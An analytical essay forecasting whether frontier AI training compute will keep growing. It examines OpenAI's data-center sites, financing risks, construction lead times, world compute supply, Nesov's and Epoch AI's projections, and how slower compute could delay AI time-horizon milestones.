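Once the last two buildings at Abilene are open, a training run there needs no further construction. OpenAI could train there even if every company stopped buying chips, as long as it paid for the site. Using the site for 90 days would cost about $2 billion at Epoch AI's yearly cost per gigawatt, or about $10 billion at the rent Google pays SpaceX. Even the higher figure is less than 8% of the $130 billion OpenAI had in September.

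OpenAI could get through the first half of 2027 without new investors even if its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and its compute spending tripled again, to $150 billion. In those six months it would take in $25 billion and spend $75 billion on compute. The $50 billion gap, plus salaries and other costs, would use up a large part of its funds but not all of them. By the end of the year the gap would be $100 billion, and OpenAI would need new investors, higher revenue or smaller commitments.

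To stop a run that starts around the turn of the year, the shock would therefore have to come by about April 2027 and be bad enough to leave OpenAI unable to pay its landlord. A halt to new investment in AI wouldn't be enough by itself. A smaller shock could still lead OpenAI to rent out the chips or use them to serve customers. But OpenAI has a reason to train, because its sales surged after GPT-6, its largest run so far, and stalled after GPT-6.2, which shows no sign of having used a larger run.

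Developers that still need to finish a cluster are more vulnerable to a fall in investment. Completing the half-built site in the example costs about $41 billion. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spend $210 billion a quarter, so their spending could fall by about 80% and a quarter's budget would still cover one such site. That is a rough limit, because the four don't pool their money and they spend some of it on other things, including Amazon's warehouses. To stop a training run in 2027, the fall would also have to come before the companies had paid for the chips, which for most of that year's clusters means by about the middle of the year.

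Builders that rely on debt could stop much sooner, after a few months without new loans. A 20% or 30% fall in investment across the industry would mostly affect sites that are still little more than land. Many of those sites already face political opposition, and Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoriums could affect 45% of planned capacity in the United States. Losing them would have little effect on the next training run, but it would leave fewer large clusters for later runs.

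## Why the forecast is weaker beyond one generation

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Builders have therefore already started work on most of the largest sites that will open by the end of 2028, and outsiders can see them. Sites for 2029 and later are mostly proposals.

Two years of warning covers the next generation well but the one after it only partly. In the table, each generation is assumed to use four times the computing capacity of the last, for the same number of days.

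| Run | H100-equivalents | Where the chips could be |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 250,000 | two buildings at Abilene |
| Next generation | 1 million | all of Abilene |
| The one after | 4 million | Hyperion, Fairwater Wisconsin or Stargate New Mexico, all due in 2028 |
| A third | 16 million | no single known site |

Almost none of the planned capacity at the three sites due in 2028 is running yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts the total planned capacity of OpenAI's seven American Stargate sites at over 9 GW, enough for 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI would have to link about four-fifths of that capacity for a run on 16 million H100-equivalents.

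Companies have many plans for later years, but a proposed data center is much weaker evidence of future training runs than a half-finished one, because a company can drop a proposal at little cost. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals for data centers above 100 MW in the first half of 2026, despite growing trouble with power, supply chains, local opposition and legislation.

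### Larger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that labs' compute would soon grow more slowly. Investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting model earns, and then decide on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger projects have longer lead times. (The lead time runs from planning a project to releasing its model.)

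| What limits the project | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

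On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Edelman and Ho wrote, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that until about 2035. A trillion dollars is 1.8 tenfold increases above $15 billion, so the last project would take about two years longer than a current one. The total delay is larger because delays accumulate from one project to the next.

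Edelman and Ho acknowledge that the effect could be half as large. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days. Better benchmarks might also let investors judge a model's value before its release.

Evidence from the year since then is mixed. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects 1.6 GW of IT power there in early 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin has been delayed by more than half a year. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025. Growth of 2.2 times a year would have raised that to $29 billion a year by mid-2026, but the company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

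That early evidence counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it. OpenAI is now paying for sites that builders started one or two years ago. If its spending tripled twice more, it would reach $450 billion a year in 2028, well into the range where Edelman and Ho think the industry needs new chip factories. A factory that opens in 2028 would have to be under construction already.

The argument applies to a lab's total compute more than to its largest run. Edelman and Ho thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years, because labs could give training a larger share of their chips. OpenAI has room to do this. A run on 400,000 chips needs about 15% of its projected fleet. A run on 60% would be four times as large without any new chips, but customers and experiments would lose most of their chips.

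So far the opposite has happened. OpenAI's fleet has grown about fourfold a year, much faster than its largest run.

### The leading labs can't outgrow the world's supply forever

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the two labs used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.Suppose the two labs start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI has done, while the world's triples, as it did in 2025. Their share then grows by a third each year:

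share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The last column shows what happens if the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year. The combined computing power of newly sold chips is growing at that rate, and growth in the world's total should move toward it.

| Years from now | Share if the world's compute triples | Share if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
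| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | impossible |
| 5 | 84% | impossible |

Counting from May 2026, the labs would need all of the world's compute by around the end of 2031 in one case and by late 2029 in the other. They would probably have trouble getting more before then, since other companies hold much of the remaining compute under long-term contracts. The labs can buy some of those users out, as Anthropic in effect did at Colossus 1, but Google, Meta and SpaceX are competing for the same chips. Together with OpenAI and Anthropic, those three probably had a little under half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If the five started at 45% and all quadrupled their compute each year, they would reach 100% in less than three years, even if the world total tripled each year.

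After that, the labs could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry quadrupled its compute too. Epoch AI calculates that AI capital expenditure would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which is already almost 1% of the world's annual output. Even doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

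Training compute would keep growing, but more slowly, if a lab could no longer increase its share of the world's compute or the share of its fleet used for its largest run. A fourfold increase would then take 15 to 18 months instead of 12. The slowdown would be more serious if spending also leveled off.

### Sites of 2 GW where the trend implies 5 GW

In 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Slowdown After 2028*, also forecast that the largest single training systems in 2027 and 2028 would need about 2 GW, including cooling and other overhead, although the trend implied 5 GW. The trend runs from 24,000 A100 chips and 22 MW in 2022, through 100,000 H100s and 150 MW in 2024, to 400,000 Blackwell chips and 900 MW in 2026. Power grew about sixfold every two years, and another sixfold increase would bring it to 5.4 GW in 2028.

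Nesov reasoned that OpenAI's announced plans, over $400 billion for 7 GW in three years, covered several separate sites and would mostly serve customers and experiments. A company planning a 5 GW training run would be building a larger single site, because a single site allows more freedom in how to train.

The sites now planned for 2028 fit this forecast well. At Epoch AI's usual ratios of total power to IT power, Fairwater Wisconsin would need 2.7 GW in total, New Mexico 2.5 GW, New Carlisle 2.3 GW and Hyperion 2.0 GW.

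In September 2026 Epoch AI found a similar shortfall in IT power. The three sites it expects to set records in 2028 have about half the power its trend predicts. When it fitted separate lines to past and planned records, growth fell from 2.3 times a year to 1.5. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because the past trend is based on only six records and the opening dates are uncertain. If past growth was slower, within the range of error Epoch AI tested, all the planned sites would be consistent with the trend.

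Computing capacity matters more for training than power does, and in June Epoch AI still expected computing capacity to return to its trend around the start of 2028. On October 30, Epoch AI cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids, one of the two sites behind that forecast, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million (*AI data centers updates*, 2026).

Even if Hyperion comes close to the trend in January 2028, later sites fall further behind. Extending Epoch AI's curve gives about 8 million H100-equivalents in mid-May, when Fairwater Wisconsin should have 4.5 million. By October the curve is near 13 million, and New Mexico is due to reach 5.1 million that quarter. Until then, the largest site would grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year, so a fourfold increase would take a little over two years. A developer could shorten that time by linking sites or training for longer.

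In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov extends the argument to cost. The computing speed of the largest training systems grew about 3.55 times a year from 2022 to 2026. Cheaper computing accounted for a factor of about 1.4, and larger budgets for the rest. Continuing the trend would require a $140 billion system in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and a $770 billion system in 2030, which probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then. Hyperion's projected cost is $61.8 billion, about twice Abilene's but less than half of the 2028 figure.

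Once budgets stop growing, training compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which rises by a factor of 1.4 a year. A fourfold increase then takes about four years. Nesov calculates that repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take 22 years at that rate. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, which would shorten this to 19 years.

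Readers of the essay thought Nesov was too pessimistic. One expected chip production to keep growing after investment slowed, giving growth of about 1.56 times a year. Another said NVIDIA's profit margins would shrink, making clusters cheaper. Nesov replied that removing all the avoidable margin would save only 2.8 years out of the 22, because prices can fall that way only once.

### Why much larger runs might still be possible by 2030

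In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is nearly 300 times the estimated compute for Astra, or about four more generations.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus of 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
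| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit, since a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW. The slower growth in its newer data doesn't rule out such a run by the end of 2030. If the largest site needs 2.7 GW in spring 2028 and site power then grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the largest site will need 6 GW in spring 2030. That leaves just enough time for the run of about seven months that Epoch AI assumed.

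The study doesn't address whether anyone would pay for a 6 GW site, which would cost $300 billion at Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. Edelman, Ho and Nesov doubt that investors will spend on that scale before they have seen much larger returns.

### What slower growth would do to AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the length of the tasks AI can complete. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

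In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, which also take compute. A lab that gets new chips more slowly therefore has smaller training runs and improves its methods more slowly. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

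Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. If that continued, the time horizon would double every nine months with compute growing 2.5-fold a year, but only about every two years with compute growing 1.4-fold a year.

A test of the model compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the training methods are nearly the same within each family. More compute lengthened the time horizon at a similar rate in both. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after an adjustment for inefficient choices of model size. But the test covered only two families, and the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

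A forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections has compute growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

The slowdown would delay harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them would come after it began. The largest Llama and Qwen models show some signs that extra compute also brings diminishing returns. If it does, the delay for one-week tasks would grow from two years to seven.

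The most doubtful assumption is that compute, rather than researchers, limits how fast training methods improve. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff to the model, halving compute growth still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%. AI systems doing research could make a much larger difference, because a lab can run thousands of copies. The model explicitly excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research without more chips, which is close to what Anthropic hopes to achieve. All the dates would also be earlier if time horizons grew faster than they did up to 2025.

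### How earlier predictions of a slowdown turned out

The slowdown in compute growth that looked unavoidable in 2022 did happen, but growth remained very fast. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) examined a trend in which the compute used for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. At constant prices, a model on that trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. They predicted that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, because of cost, chip shortages and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors.

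They were right that the trend would break, and the break may have started before they published, as they suspected. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about one-eightieth.

Lohn and Musser expected compute to keep growing, but they wrongly thought progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year for at least two more years, and Astra probably used over 2,000 times as much as GPT-3. Astra also used more than 100,000 GPUs, compared with 4,480 for a leading model at the time of their forecast, although experts they cited had doubted that developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more processors.

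Another forecaster, writing online in 2024, estimated a 33% chance that the number of GPUs in the largest runs would grow much more slowly right after GPT-5 because of the electricity required. The forecaster assumed that GPT-5 would need about 250,000 GPUs and 250 MW, and that a successor ten times as large would need a 2.5 GW site, which might take four years to build.

GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5, so the sequence the forecaster expected never began. The number of GPUs did grow slowly, from about 25,000 for GPT-4 to more than 100,000 for Astra four years later. But a chip shortage and cheaper post-training seem to have slowed growth more than electricity did, and growth was already slow before GPT-5. The forecaster correctly expected developers to turn to more efficient software, longer thinking at inference and training across several sites.

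The newer predictions are harder to score because the largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is still Grok 4, from 2025. Released models also lag behind the clusters that train them. If the growth of training systems slows after 2026, Nesov expects that outsiders may not see the slowdown in released models until 2028 or 2029.
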